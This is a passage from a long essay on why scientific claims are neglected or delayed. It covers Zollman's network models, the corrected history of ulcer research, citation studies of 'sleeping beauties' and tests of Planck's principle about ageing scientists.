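A claim with a 9 per cent chance of being true may still be worth checking, even though disbelief is justified. Suppose checking a claim takes one laboratory six months. Checking all 100 claims takes 50 laboratory-years and should turn up one that is true. If laboratories check only the claims that already have evidence of this strength, they need about 11 checks, or five and a half laboratory-years, to find each true claim, but they will miss any true claim whose first evidence was poor.

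Checks can give wrong results. If only one of 100 claims is true, and a check confirms 80 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones, checking all 100 will produce about five false confirmations and probably one true one. A field that tested everything and believed whatever passed once would accept more errors than discoveries. This is the best argument for filtering claims before checking them, because it would hold even if laboratories had unlimited time.

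On the other hand, missing the true claim usually delays the discovery, since somebody is likely to find the same thing later. For a minor result, a delay of twenty years may do less harm than spending 50 laboratory-years on checking. For the chemical nature of the gene, or the cause of a common disease, it would do far more. It therefore makes sense to consider how much a claim would matter as well as how likely it is to be true, and to check some claims that almost everyone thinks are false.

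A single laboratory can check a claim like memory transfer while everyone else gets on with other work. The calculation is therefore a reason for most scientists to ignore the claim, but not for all of them to. Under Polanyi's filter, nobody is assigned to check it, and each scientist has good reason to leave that to somebody else.

### The ideas that nobody remembers

The figure of 1 in 100 is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Anyone who estimated it from the cases of Mendel, Avery and Wegener would get it badly wrong, because almost nobody writes about the neglected ideas that were mistaken.

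Hook supplies some of the missing cases in a reply to Henry Bauer, who had argued that science stifles dissent. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann announced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures. Many laboratories tried to reproduce his result. Nearly all failed, and most of the few that reported success later withdrew their claims. Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, claimed that DNA solutions gave off electromagnetic signals even when so diluted that no DNA could be left.

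Accepting a false claim can also do great harm. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg insisted that HIV does not cause AIDS. The South African government followed his view and held back effective treatment and prevention. Hook puts the resulting avoidable deaths at more than 300,000.

Hook's cases show that eminent dissenters are often wrong, but the cases are weaker support for ignoring dissenters, because researchers tested the claims about vitamin C and cold fusion before rejecting them. They probably did so because both claims came from famous people and promised enormous benefits. Researchers might never have tested the same claim from an unknown chemist.

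People also forget some neglected ideas that were right. Mendel's paper is famous because three botanists came back to the subject in 1900. If a true claim was ignored and nobody returned to the question, it would be as little known today as a false one, so some of the harm from neglect is hidden. To estimate what share of neglected claims were right, a historian would have to list every anomalous claim published in some past year and trace what became of each.

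### Zollman's models

A different argument for slowness comes from computer models of scientists who learn from each other. Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results, though it then takes longer to reach the right answer.

His model resembles a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time, but not whether the new one is slightly better (50.1 per cent) or slightly worse (49.9 per cent). Each starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she currently thinks is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update her confidence based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

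Suppose the new drug is better but does badly in the first few rounds by chance. If every doctor sees every result, all of them may give it up at once. No new evidence about it then appears, and the mistake becomes permanent. If the doctors stand in a ring and each sees only the results of two neighbours, news of the bad results spreads slowly. Some doctors go on using the new drug, and their later results can persuade the others to use it again.

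The slowness that helps in this model differs from the kind Polanyi defended. Polanyi wanted scientists to be slow to take up an implausible claim. In the model, the danger is that everyone drops an option too quickly, and the remedy is for a few people to keep working on it. If all scientists treated every implausible claim as physicists treated Rayleigh's experiments, nobody would gather the evidence that could show which ones were true.

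Zollman later found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as limited communication. Doctors whose first opinions are hard to shift keep trying both drugs for longer, and then it helps for everyone to see all the results. But combining stubbornness with limited communication works badly. Doctors in that situation often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, and disagreement helps only while people are learning from it. *Better than Best* describes a related effect in a later model. A group whose members copy a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own can outperform a group whose members always copy the best one.

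### The ulcer story and its correction

Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living in the stomach. His staining method was unsuited to detecting the spiral bacteria later linked to ulcers. On the usual account, everyone believed him, dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and spent thirty years trying to reduce stomach acid. Then two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in patients' stomachs. Most people did not believe them at first, and Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria to support their claim. They shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

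Resistance played some part in their reception. Walter Peterson, one of the doctors who had doubted them, told Good Morning America that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and came across as a zealot.

Palmer's role is much more doubtful. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word that includes it. The search did not cover papers in other languages, but it strongly suggests that most researchers had dropped the bacterial idea before Palmer published.

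Doctors had several reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not repeat their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in the teeth and tonsils and advised surgeons to remove them. Cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion also seemed to treat ulcers, and the rise in ulcers among soldiers during the Second World War made stress look like a cause.

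Ulcer research is therefore a poor example of a single misleading result spreading too fast. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example, because a widely read result has more readers who can spot its faults. In this case, Freedberg and Barron had already pointed out in a small published study that the kind of stain Palmer used was unsuitable, and Palmer cited that study.

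The corrected history supports caution more than the usual one does, because failed replications are a good reason to lose interest in a hypothesis. But it does not fully excuse the field. Freedberg and Barron had also found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, and hardly anyone followed this up. Researchers in the 1950s already had methods that could have answered each of the main objections to the bacterial hypothesis. If a few more laboratories had used the right stain, many patients might have avoided years of illness.

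### When sharing less helps

The modelling result also applies in fewer cases than it first seemed to. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings, running each at least 10,000 times. The ring did noticeably better only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

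With a hundred doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the ring always found the better drug, while the fully connected group did so 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Few fields would accept a hundredfold delay to avoid an error that happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

Rosenstock and colleagues never found a case in Zollman's model where the connected group did better, so sharing less may be safer whenever speed does not matter. But nobody knows which real fields resemble the settings where sharing less helps. Rosenstock and colleagues also mention models with other assumptions in which more communication is better, for example when some participants are biased and only want to persuade others of their view.

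Even where the effect is real, they think there are better remedies than withholding evidence from scientists. A field can set a standard for how much data it needs before it accepts or drops a theory, and some scientists can go on testing the theory that looks worse. Both remedies let everyone see all the evidence.

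## How common long delays are in the citation record

Nobody has traced what became of every claim published in a given year, but citation databases allow a rough substitute. They record which later papers cited each of many millions of papers and when, so a computer can find "sleeping beauties", the papers whose citations come late.

The physicist Anthony van Raan and his group at Leiden University evaluated research partly by its citations. Scientists sometimes told him that their neglected papers were ahead of their time. He called this the "Mendel syndrome" and wanted to know how often such claims were likely to be true.

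### Length, depth and intensity

*Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) defines a sleeping beauty by three measures. The length of the sleep is the number of years after publication in which the paper gets few citations. The depth is how few it gets in that time. Van Raan called a sleep deep if the paper averaged at most one citation a year, and less deep if it averaged between one and two. The intensity of the awakening is the number of citations a year over the four years after the sleep. He excluded self-citations.

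Of about a million articles published in 1988, 48 slept deeply for ten years and then got more than 20 citations in the next four. Another 311 did so after a less deep sleep. From his counts for different years and thresholds, van Raan fitted a formula for the number of sleeping beauties, *N*:

*N* ∝ *s*^(−2.7) × *c*^(2.5) × *w*^(−6.6)

Here *s* is the length of the sleep, *c* the citations during it and *w* the citations during the awakening. Doubling the length of the sleep divides the number of awakenings by about 6.5, and doubling the intensity of the awakening divides it by almost 100.

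Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, repeated the exercise on about 7.2 million medical papers and found that long sleeps became rarer relative to short ones over time. Among papers from 1980 to 1984, ten-year sleeps were about a quarter as common as five-year sleeps (75 against 291). Among papers from 1998 to 2002, they were an eighth as common (194 against 1,568). By their counts, ten-year sleeps still rose from about 0.9 to 1.3 per 10,000 papers between the two periods, but five-year sleeps rose faster. Van Raan and Winnink nevertheless think that long sleeps are probably becoming less frequent.

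In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) found that the number of sleeping beauties in physics rose from between 15 and 20 a year in the early 1980s to between 30 and 45 in the early 1990s. The rise remained after allowing for the larger number of papers. Growth may still explain some of it, because an old paper can more easily reach a fixed threshold of five citations a year when there are more new papers that could cite it. In medicine, the share of five-year sleeps stopped rising in the late 1990s. Van Raan and Winnink conjecture that better access to publications was the reason, which would fit the view that obscurity causes some of the shorter waits.

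### The beauty coefficient

Counts like these depend heavily on where the thresholds are. Van Raan tried 72 combinations on the physics papers and found anything from 3,994 sleeping beauties to none. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a score that needs no thresholds, the beauty coefficient. It uses a straight line from the citations a paper got in its year of publication to the citations it got in its best year. For each year up to the peak, one takes the gap between the line and the actual citations and divides it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient *B* is the sum:

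*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

where *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line in year *t* and *c*ₜ the number of citations in that year.

Suppose a paper gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 citations in its first five years. The line passes through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so the gaps are 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 0. The first four are divided by 1 and the last is 0, so *B* is 15. A paper with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 citations has the same peak but lies exactly on its line, so it scores 0. The division matters when a few citations arrive early. If the first paper had got 5 citations in its fourth year, that year's gap would be 2.5, dividing by 5 would reduce it to 0.5, and *B* would be 8.

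If a paper has no citations before its peak year, its score equals half the citations in that year multiplied by one less than the number of years to the peak. A peak of ten citations after 20 years gives a score of 95, as does a peak of 38 after six years. A high score can therefore mean a long wait followed by a modest peak or a short wait followed by a much higher one. Ke and colleagues date the awakening to the year in which the citation curve lies furthest from the straight line between its start and its peak.

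They calculated *B* for 22,379,244 papers published since 1900 across the natural and social sciences, and separately for 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. The scores form a continuous range with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. To see whether chance could produce the high scores, they reshuffled the physics citations, keeping each paper's citation total and the order of publication. The highest score fell from 1,722 to 30. A model in which papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have also did not reproduce the highest scores.

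Ke and colleagues show that no natural boundary separates sleeping beauties from other papers, and they conclude that sleeping beauties are far from exceptional. But their figures agree with earlier ones that a long wait followed by even moderate success is uncommon. On their measure of delayed recognition, a paper needs a score of about 33 to be in the top 1 per cent, and eight years without citations followed by ten in one year is enough to reach it. The top 0.1 per cent requires a score of about 90, and twenty years without citations followed by ten in one year is enough.

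### How rare the awakenings are

In *The myth of delayed recognition* (The Scientist, 2004), Eugene Garfield and Wolfgang Glänzel argued that long delays are rare. They searched 450,000 articles from 1980 for those that were rarely cited for five years and highly cited over the next fifteen, and found 1.3 per 10,000.

Ye and Bornmann (2016), in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, proposed a successor to the beauty coefficient that also detects the reverse pattern, an early burst of citations that fades. They draw a line from the origin to a peak in a paper's citations and measure its angle to the time axis. A peak of 30 citations in the third year gives an angle of about 84 degrees, and a peak of 12 in the thirtieth gives about 22. A paper can have one angle for an early peak and another for a late one, whereas the beauty coefficient uses only the highest peak. However,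 the method brings back thresholds, because somebody has to decide which angles count. Among 166,870 natural-science articles from 1980, they found 5,718 with a typical early burst and 126 typical sleeping beauties, a ratio of 45 to 1.

| Count | Papers searched | Quiet period | Awakening | Cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Raan, 2004 | All articles of 1988 | At most 1 citation a year for 10 years | More than 20 in 4 years | 0.5 |
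| The Scientist, 2004 | Articles of 1980 | Rarely cited for 5 years | At least 50 in 15 years, or 10 times the journal's norm | 1.3 |
| van Raan, 2015 | Little-cited physics papers, 1980–1994 | At most 1 a year for 10 years | At least 5 a year for 10 years | 3.8 |
| Ye and Bornmann, 2016 | Natural-science articles of 1980 | At most 2 a year, with at least 10 years between peaks | More than 20 in 4 years | 7.6 |
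| van Raan and Winnink, 2019 | Little-cited medical papers, 1980–2007 | At most 1 a year for 5 years | At least 5 a year for 5 years | 12 |

The rates are all well below 1 per cent, but they differ by a factor of more than 20, mainly because the studies set different minimum waits and different criteria for an awakening. The studies also divide by different totals, since two of them include only papers that had already gone through a quiet period.

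*Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) takes a rate of 0.01 per cent for long delays from earlier work. Because such delays are rare, it looks for outstanding researchers by checking whether their papers from the last few years are on course to be highly cited. Ke and colleagues warn against these short-term measures, because many sleeping beauties became influential more than 50 years after publication.

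The rate of long delays among all papers doesn't show how often important work is delayed, since most papers never become important. The medical data allow a rough correction. Van Raan and Winnink found 343 papers from 2000 that were rarely cited for five years and then cited much more often, and 57 per cent of them ended up among the most-cited tenth of that year's medical papers. That tenth contained about 29,000 papers, so about one in 150 of them had been delayed in this way. Counting delays of other lengths might double that share. Long delays are several times more common among highly cited papers than among papers in general, though still unusual.

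### The papers with the highest scores

Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption in solutions has the highest score in the larger database, 11,600, and awoke in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points ranks sixth and also awoke in 2002. It contains the idea behind principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few. The 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete ranks fourteenth, and its citations took off in 1994. Physics, chemistry and mathematics produce a large share of the top 0.1 per cent, and the third-largest category is journals that cover all of science, such as *Nature* and *Science*.

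These are hardly obscure places to publish, and the authors were often well known. Van Raan found the same for his 389 physics cases. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced the most of these papers, followed by Cambridge, and the countries of origin matched those of physics papers in general. The most common journal was *Physics Letters B*, which particle physicists read. Obscurity, which people once blamed for Mendel's neglect, explains few of these delays, although a paper in a prominent journal can still be unknown to people in another field.

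Some of the sleeping beauties in physics awoke as a group. Five papers published between 1951 and 1960 on double exchange, a mechanism that makes certain manganese compounds both magnetic and conducting, awoke in 1994. By then, physicists had become interested in how strongly a magnetic field changes the electrical resistance of such compounds. Since the papers cite one another, a reader who found one could easily have found the rest. The delay seems to have come from low interest in the subject as a whole, so making any single paper easier to find would probably not have shortened it much.

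### Awakening from another discipline

Ke and colleagues think that many top sleeping beauties awake when a community in another discipline finds a use for them. For about 80 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from journals in other disciplines. Papers with lower scores typically had much smaller shares. This is good evidence that the top papers found their late success outside their home fields. It does not show what share of them were awakened by someone in another discipline, because it counts all the citations a paper ever got and does not identify the one that started the rise.

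In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary described the friendships in a small social group that split in two. Almost nobody cited the paper for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used his friendship data to test a method for finding communities in networks, and the data became a standard test case. Network scientists needed the data but had little interest in his theory of how groups divide.

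Garfield's 1955 paper proposing a citation index began to attract many more citations around 2000, partly because of his later articles. The phrase "impact factor", the name of a measure used to rank journals, then became prominent in the titles of papers citing it. The new readers had come to the paper through a debate about whether such measures were fair. In neither case did the rise in citations mean that specialists had at last accepted a claim they had doubted or ignored.

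Following van Raan, people call the paper that starts the rise in citations the prince. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* describes a model in which others learn of the old paper from the prince, cite the two together, and may build a new subfield around them. The most extreme case in van Raan's 2004 study, which went a little differently, was a 1986 paper by L. J. Romans on a model in supergravity, a theory that joins gravity to particle physics. It had no citations for ten years and 64 in the next four. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski, a string theorist at Santa Barbara, rediscovered the phenomenon Romans had described. A colleague remembered Romans's paper only after that, probably because Romans had worked in the same institute.

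Romans's case is close to what Stent meant by a premature discovery, since string theorists had little use for the result until their own work reached it. Romans's paper also supplied little of the new knowledge. Polchinski had already found the phenomenon, and physicists cited Romans for having found it first.

### Sleeping beauties in patents

Inventors sometimes use results that other scientists are ignoring. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) found that patents had cited 16 per cent of the physics sleeping beauties, 23 per cent of those in chemistry and 29 per cent of those in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4 per cent of all papers. The comparison is generous to the sleeping beauties. By definition each had collected at least 50 citations in ten years, whereas the 4 per cent includes papers that nobody ever cited. (The Brazilian science magazine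 Pesquisa FAPESP reports that patents awakened 16 per cent of the physics papers, but this is the share that patents cited at any time, before or after the awakening.)

In medicine, patents cited 663 of the 5,247 papers with five-year sleeps. They cited 313 of the 5,247, or about 6 per cent, during the sleep, before many scientists had done so. The inventors did not necessarily use these papers, because patent examiners add references too.

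Van Raan and Winnink also report that the first patent citation has been coming earlier. Among sleeping beauties that patents cite at all, about a quarter of those published in the 1980s had a patent citation within five years, compared with 70 to 80 per cent of those from the 2000s. Some of this trend results from the cutoff in their patent records, which ended in 2016. A paper from 2007 was counted only if a patent cited it within about ten years, while a paper from 1980 had 36. Newer papers that patents first cited later are therefore missing, which raises the share cited within five years. First citations may still be coming earlier, since the number of patents has grown and more of them cite science, but the figures overstate the trend.

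### Acceptance without citations

Some of the highest beauty scores belong to ideas that did not have to wait for acceptance. Irving Langmuir's 1916 paper on the structure of solids awoke in 2003 by this measure, but chemists preferred his account of adsorption to Polanyi's from the start, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1932 for his work on surfaces. John Watson's 1913 manifesto for behaviourism awoke in 1968, after behaviourists had dominated American psychology for decades. Abraham Maslow's 1943 theory of human motivation awoke in 1998, long after it had become a staple of textbooks. Niels Bohr published a reply to Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen within months.

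Citations to papers like these probably rose late because of a change in who was writing papers and whom they thought it proper to cite. Eleven of the fifteen top papers awoke between 1997 and 2007, when far more scientists were publishing and old articles were becoming easy to find online.

Customs of attribution can also leave a paper largely uncited for a long time. In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that numbers in many collections begin with a 1 much more often than with a 9. Frank Benford published the same pattern, now called Benford's law, in 1938. According to *On (Newcomb-)Benford's law* (2026), Newcomb's paper went largely uncited for 110 years and Benford's for 31. At first people did not cite Newcomb because they had never heard of him. Later, many authors who knew of his paper still cited only Benford's. By December 2025, Benford's paper had 2,776 citations on Google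 Scholar and Newcomb's had 1,483. The 110-year delay is therefore a poor measure of how long the pattern itself went unused.

Whether a paper counts as a sleeping beauty can also depend on the database and the counting rule. In September 2025, Mir and Ausloos found 45 citations to Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition in Scopus, 93 in the Web of Science and 205 on Google Scholar. By van Raan's rules, which exclude self-citations, the paper slept until 2007 and is a sleeping beauty. It does not qualify under Garfield's own rules, which include self-citations, because he cited it too often himself in its first decade.

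### Results that never show up

These counts leave out results that scientists discuss but do not use, because the discussion produces citations. Scientists discussed Avery's paper and Wegener's theory in print throughout the delay, so of the three famous cases only Mendel's has the citation history of a sleeping beauty. The rates in the table therefore exclude the kind of delay that Stent and Barber cared about most.

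Citations may also be a poor guide to influence between fields. The sociologist James Evans helped build a model that traces influence through the wording of later papers. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *A new model reveals forgotten influencers and "sleeping beauties" of science*, ideas that crossed disciplines tended to change what people wrote more than citations to those ideas would suggest. Evans's group attributes this to social distance, since the later author has few ties to the person who had the idea.

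The beauty coefficient is still in use, for instance in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), but several recent studies try to measure the uptake of ideas more directly. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) scores a paper as prescient if its combination of topics or of cited journals was unusual when it appeared and became common later. Such a paper may get few citations even though the field moved in its direction, so it would look like a failure by citation count and never count as a sleeping beauty.

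*Citations Are Late* (2026) classifies papers by the beliefs they express, using labels from people and a language model. In research on language processing, beliefs began to shift five quarters before the breakthrough of mid-2017. In computer vision, the first sign of a shift came one quarter after AlexNet, the 2012 program that transformed image recognition. A common index of how disruptive a paper is, by comparison, is informative only after five years of citations. The method is promising for measuring acceptance, but both shifts were already well known, so they are a weak test of whether it can find one that nobody has noticed.

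The largest gap concerns papers that never awoke. Ke and colleagues left out papers without a single citation, which made up 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in their database. Van Raan and Winnink counted almost 4.3 million medical papers that got few citations in their first five years and never passed the threshold in the next five. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers stay that way "simply because they are not interesting". He is very likely right, but citation counts can't show what proportion that is, because a sound result that everyone overlooked and a worthless one can both have no citations. The forgotten solutions to Erdős's problems were found only because mathematicians already had a list of questions to match them against.

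## Whether delays end with new people or new knowledge

A citation curve shows when scientists began using a paper, but not whether that happened because old opponents retired or because a new discovery made the paper useful. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing who took up the result and what they had learned since it was published.

Planck's principle is that opponents of a new idea die rather than change their minds. Nintil's *age and science* notes that Darwin and his ally Thomas Huxley had earlier expected the young to accept new ideas and the old to resist them.

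### How fast turnover can work

Scientific careers are long, so turnover is slow. Suppose everyone in a field works for 40 years and the field stays the same size. One person in 40 is replaced each year, so after five years only one in eight is a newcomer. If every newcomer believed a new theory and no veteran did, believers would make up half the field after 20 years.

A field's membership turns over faster when the field is growing. If the field expands by 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in about ten years, newcomers make up about 31 per cent of its members after five years and a majority after a little over nine. The prevailing opinion in a fast-growing field can therefore change within a decade through new members alone.

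According to the physicist James Trefil, data supporting moving continents began to arrive in the mid-1960s, and earth scientists adopted plate tectonics in less than five years. Most of them must already have been in the profession, so the change came mainly from scientists changing their minds.

A geophysicist who took part in the shift to plate tectonics recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that researchers adopted the theory before anyone had demonstrated it, while a few major observations still seemed to contradict it. They set those observations aside because the theory explained so many of their other measurements.

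### Age and the acceptance of a theory

Historians can test Planck's principle more directly by comparing the ages of scientists who accepted a theory early with those of scientists who accepted it late or never. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond did this for evolution in a 1978 paper in *Science*. According to Hektoen International, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869, and found that age had no influence on acceptance. Other accounts of the study call age a minor factor. A modest effect would be hard to detect among only 78 people, but an effect as strong as Planck's principle implies should have been obvious.

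Geology fits Planck's principle even less well. Peter Messeri found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Zurich was an exception. Helmut Weissert, who was a student there in the late 1960s, told the European Geosciences Union (EGU) that younger staff were increasingly convinced, while Rudolf Trümpy, the professor of Alpine geology, said that the theory sounded interesting but did not work for the Alps. Trümpy's objection was about the rocks he knew best, and a younger expert on the Alps might have raised it too.

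Older scientists might plausibly be the first to support a disputed theory. Zuckerman and Lederberg argue that risky research falls mostly to established scientists, whose careers can survive a failure, and to people on the margins, who have little to lose. Those in between need a steady run of publications. Publicly supporting a disputed theory carries a similar risk, so a professor with a secure post may find it easier than a lecturer without one.

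Hull and Messeri both studied theories that turned out to be right. A scientist who doubted every new theory would look stubborn in their data, even though that scientist would have been right about cold fusion. The two studies can show whether older scientists were slower to accept a good idea, but not whether they were worse at judging ideas.

### When a leading scientist dies

Most new ideas are much smaller than evolution or plate tectonics, and opponents may find them easier to hold back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) accepted that earlier tests had found little support for Planck's principle, but pointed out that scientists lose a great deal by ignoring a true revolution. They therefore tested the principle on ordinary biomedical research.

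"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019) studies 452 elite life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They came from a pool of 12,935, identified mainly by funding, citations, patents and honours. The study took the papers from the last five years of each star's life on which the star was the last author, which in biology usually means the head of the laboratory. For each paper, a PubMed program found other articles on the same subject by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts, and each such group counted as one subfield. Because the method ignores who cited or worked with whom, it can find people who shared the star's interests without knowing the star.

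This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. For comparison, Azoulay and his colleagues built another 31,142 around papers by stars who were still alive. Each of these papers appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, with a similar number of authors and citations and a last author of similar age, within five years.

The comparison matters because publication in these subfields tended to fall anyway after a peak about two years before the death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders published 100 papers a year in a star's subfield before the death and 90 a year afterwards, while the figure in matching subfields fell from 100 to 83. The death would then appear to have raised outsiders' publication by about 8 per cent, since 90 is about 8 per cent more than 83.

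The actual result was close to this. Papers by scientists who had never published with the star rose by 8.6 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent. The co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Both effects grew over the following years. They also appeared after both sudden deaths and long illnesses, so they do not depend on dying scientists having arranged their succession.

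Judged by citations, the new papers were unusually good. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up in the most-cited 1 per cent of their year rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. The growth came from papers that cited no work from the subfield, and it was larger among papers that did not cite the star. These papers dealt with the subfield's main questions but drew on newer work from elsewhere.

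This is good evidence that one field can go without usable knowledge that already exists in another. The newcomers' ideas were already available in other fields, and the newcomers were free to bring them in earlier.

However, the newcomers were not the new generation that Planck had in mind. Most of the growth came from researchers who had been working on something else, and very few of the papers came from scientists publishing for the first time. Most of the growth also followed the deaths of younger stars, while the deaths of older ones had little effect. Under Planck's principle, growth should have been greatest when the oldest opponents died.

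The stars do not seem to have kept people out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a funding panel of the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues found that papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent in the subfields of the half of the stars with more total citations, and by about 4 per cent in those of the other half. They infer that outsiders had stayed away to avoid competing with a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders also seemed to enter where the star's former co-authors sat on funding panels, though the estimates are less certain and could reflect other differences between the subfields.

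*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the rise of deep learning in AI, also argues that established scientists' position and influence often matter more than their age. That would explain why historians who compare scientists' birth dates find that age has so little effect.

The benefit to science as a whole is unclear. The newcomers did not publish more in total, because they gave up work in other subfields to enter these. They also did not overturn what the star had believed, and their papers were not especially disruptive on a measure of how far a paper displaces earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues instead describe many small changes of direction. The study therefore shows that a dominant person can delay new approaches, but not that such a person can keep a true theory from being accepted. It also covers only the life sciences, where most researchers work in small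 specialised groups.

### Ageing and the use of older ideas

*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study in *Science* by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans, who followed the careers of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. As scientists grew older, their papers made more new connections between existing areas of work but were less likely to be disruptive, that is, to displace earlier work. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the works in its reference list.

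The works a scientist cited were about a month older for each year of their career. The study also found that as the average age of a field's scientists rises, the ideas they use age more than proportionally, partly because younger people face pressure to use older work. Evans concludes that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them".

If the average age of the work a scientist cites rises by a month a year, then after a 40-year career they cite work that is a little over three years older, when cited, than the work they cited at the start. This suggests a gradual attachment to familiar literature rather than active opposition to new ideas. Disruption scores measure scientists' own papers, and a person can accept a colleague's new theory while still publishing work that does not displace anything.

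Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, examined whether scientists can avoid this narrowing. They measured how readily each scientist entered new fields with the formula

*F* ∼ *N*^β

where *N* is the number of papers the scientist has published so far and *F* the number of fields they cover. The larger β is, the faster the scientist moves into new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers multiplied his fields by about 1.6. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, with a β of 0.23, it multiplied them by about 1.2.

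Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with age in every group. At every stage, though, the quarter with the highest β had a better chance than the quarter with the lowest β, and after four decades their chance was about the same as the lowest quarter's had been at the start. They also relied less on the literature they had met in training.

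Lin and colleagues suggest that entering a new field makes a scientist a newcomer again and weakens old attachments. This agrees with the finding that experienced scientists from elsewhere rejuvenated fields after star scientists died. But Lin and colleagues' data cannot show that changing fields keeps people open to new ideas, since people who were already open may be more likely to move.

In biomedicine, *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* finds that younger researchers are more likely to build on recent ideas, identified from the words in nearly all articles published since 1946. Teams with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to do so. If experience only made people resistant to new ideas, an experienced last author should have made a team less likely to use them.

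### The slow start of novel papers

An idea can catch on slowly even if no influential person blocks it. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) examined research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations.

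Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most-cited 1 per cent in the long run, but they had fewer citations in the first few years and tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected. Their eventual success also varied more, and many had little success.

"Bias" is only one explanation for the slow start. A paper that joins two distant fields may be obscure because few readers know both, or others may have to learn unfamiliar methods before they can use it. Sensible caution would also produce a slow start if novel papers often fail, since readers would have good reason to wait.

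*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a preference for the familiar. It measured how willing scientists were to adopt research ideas generated by AI. Individual scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work. Novelty made them only slightly more willing, about as much as feasibility did. Such a preference slows the spread of ideas between fields more than within them, and it need not involve hostility.

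### Sex in bacteria

A postmature discovery is one that scientists could have made much earlier. Zuckerman and Lederberg's definition also requires that scientists at that time could have seen why the result mattered. This kind of delay differs from the neglect of a discovery already made, but it helps to show whether people can be the obstacle.

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and Lederberg studied his own discovery, with Edward Tatum, that bacteria can exchange genes. They checked his memories against documents from the time because they thought people tend to falsify their memories without realizing it.

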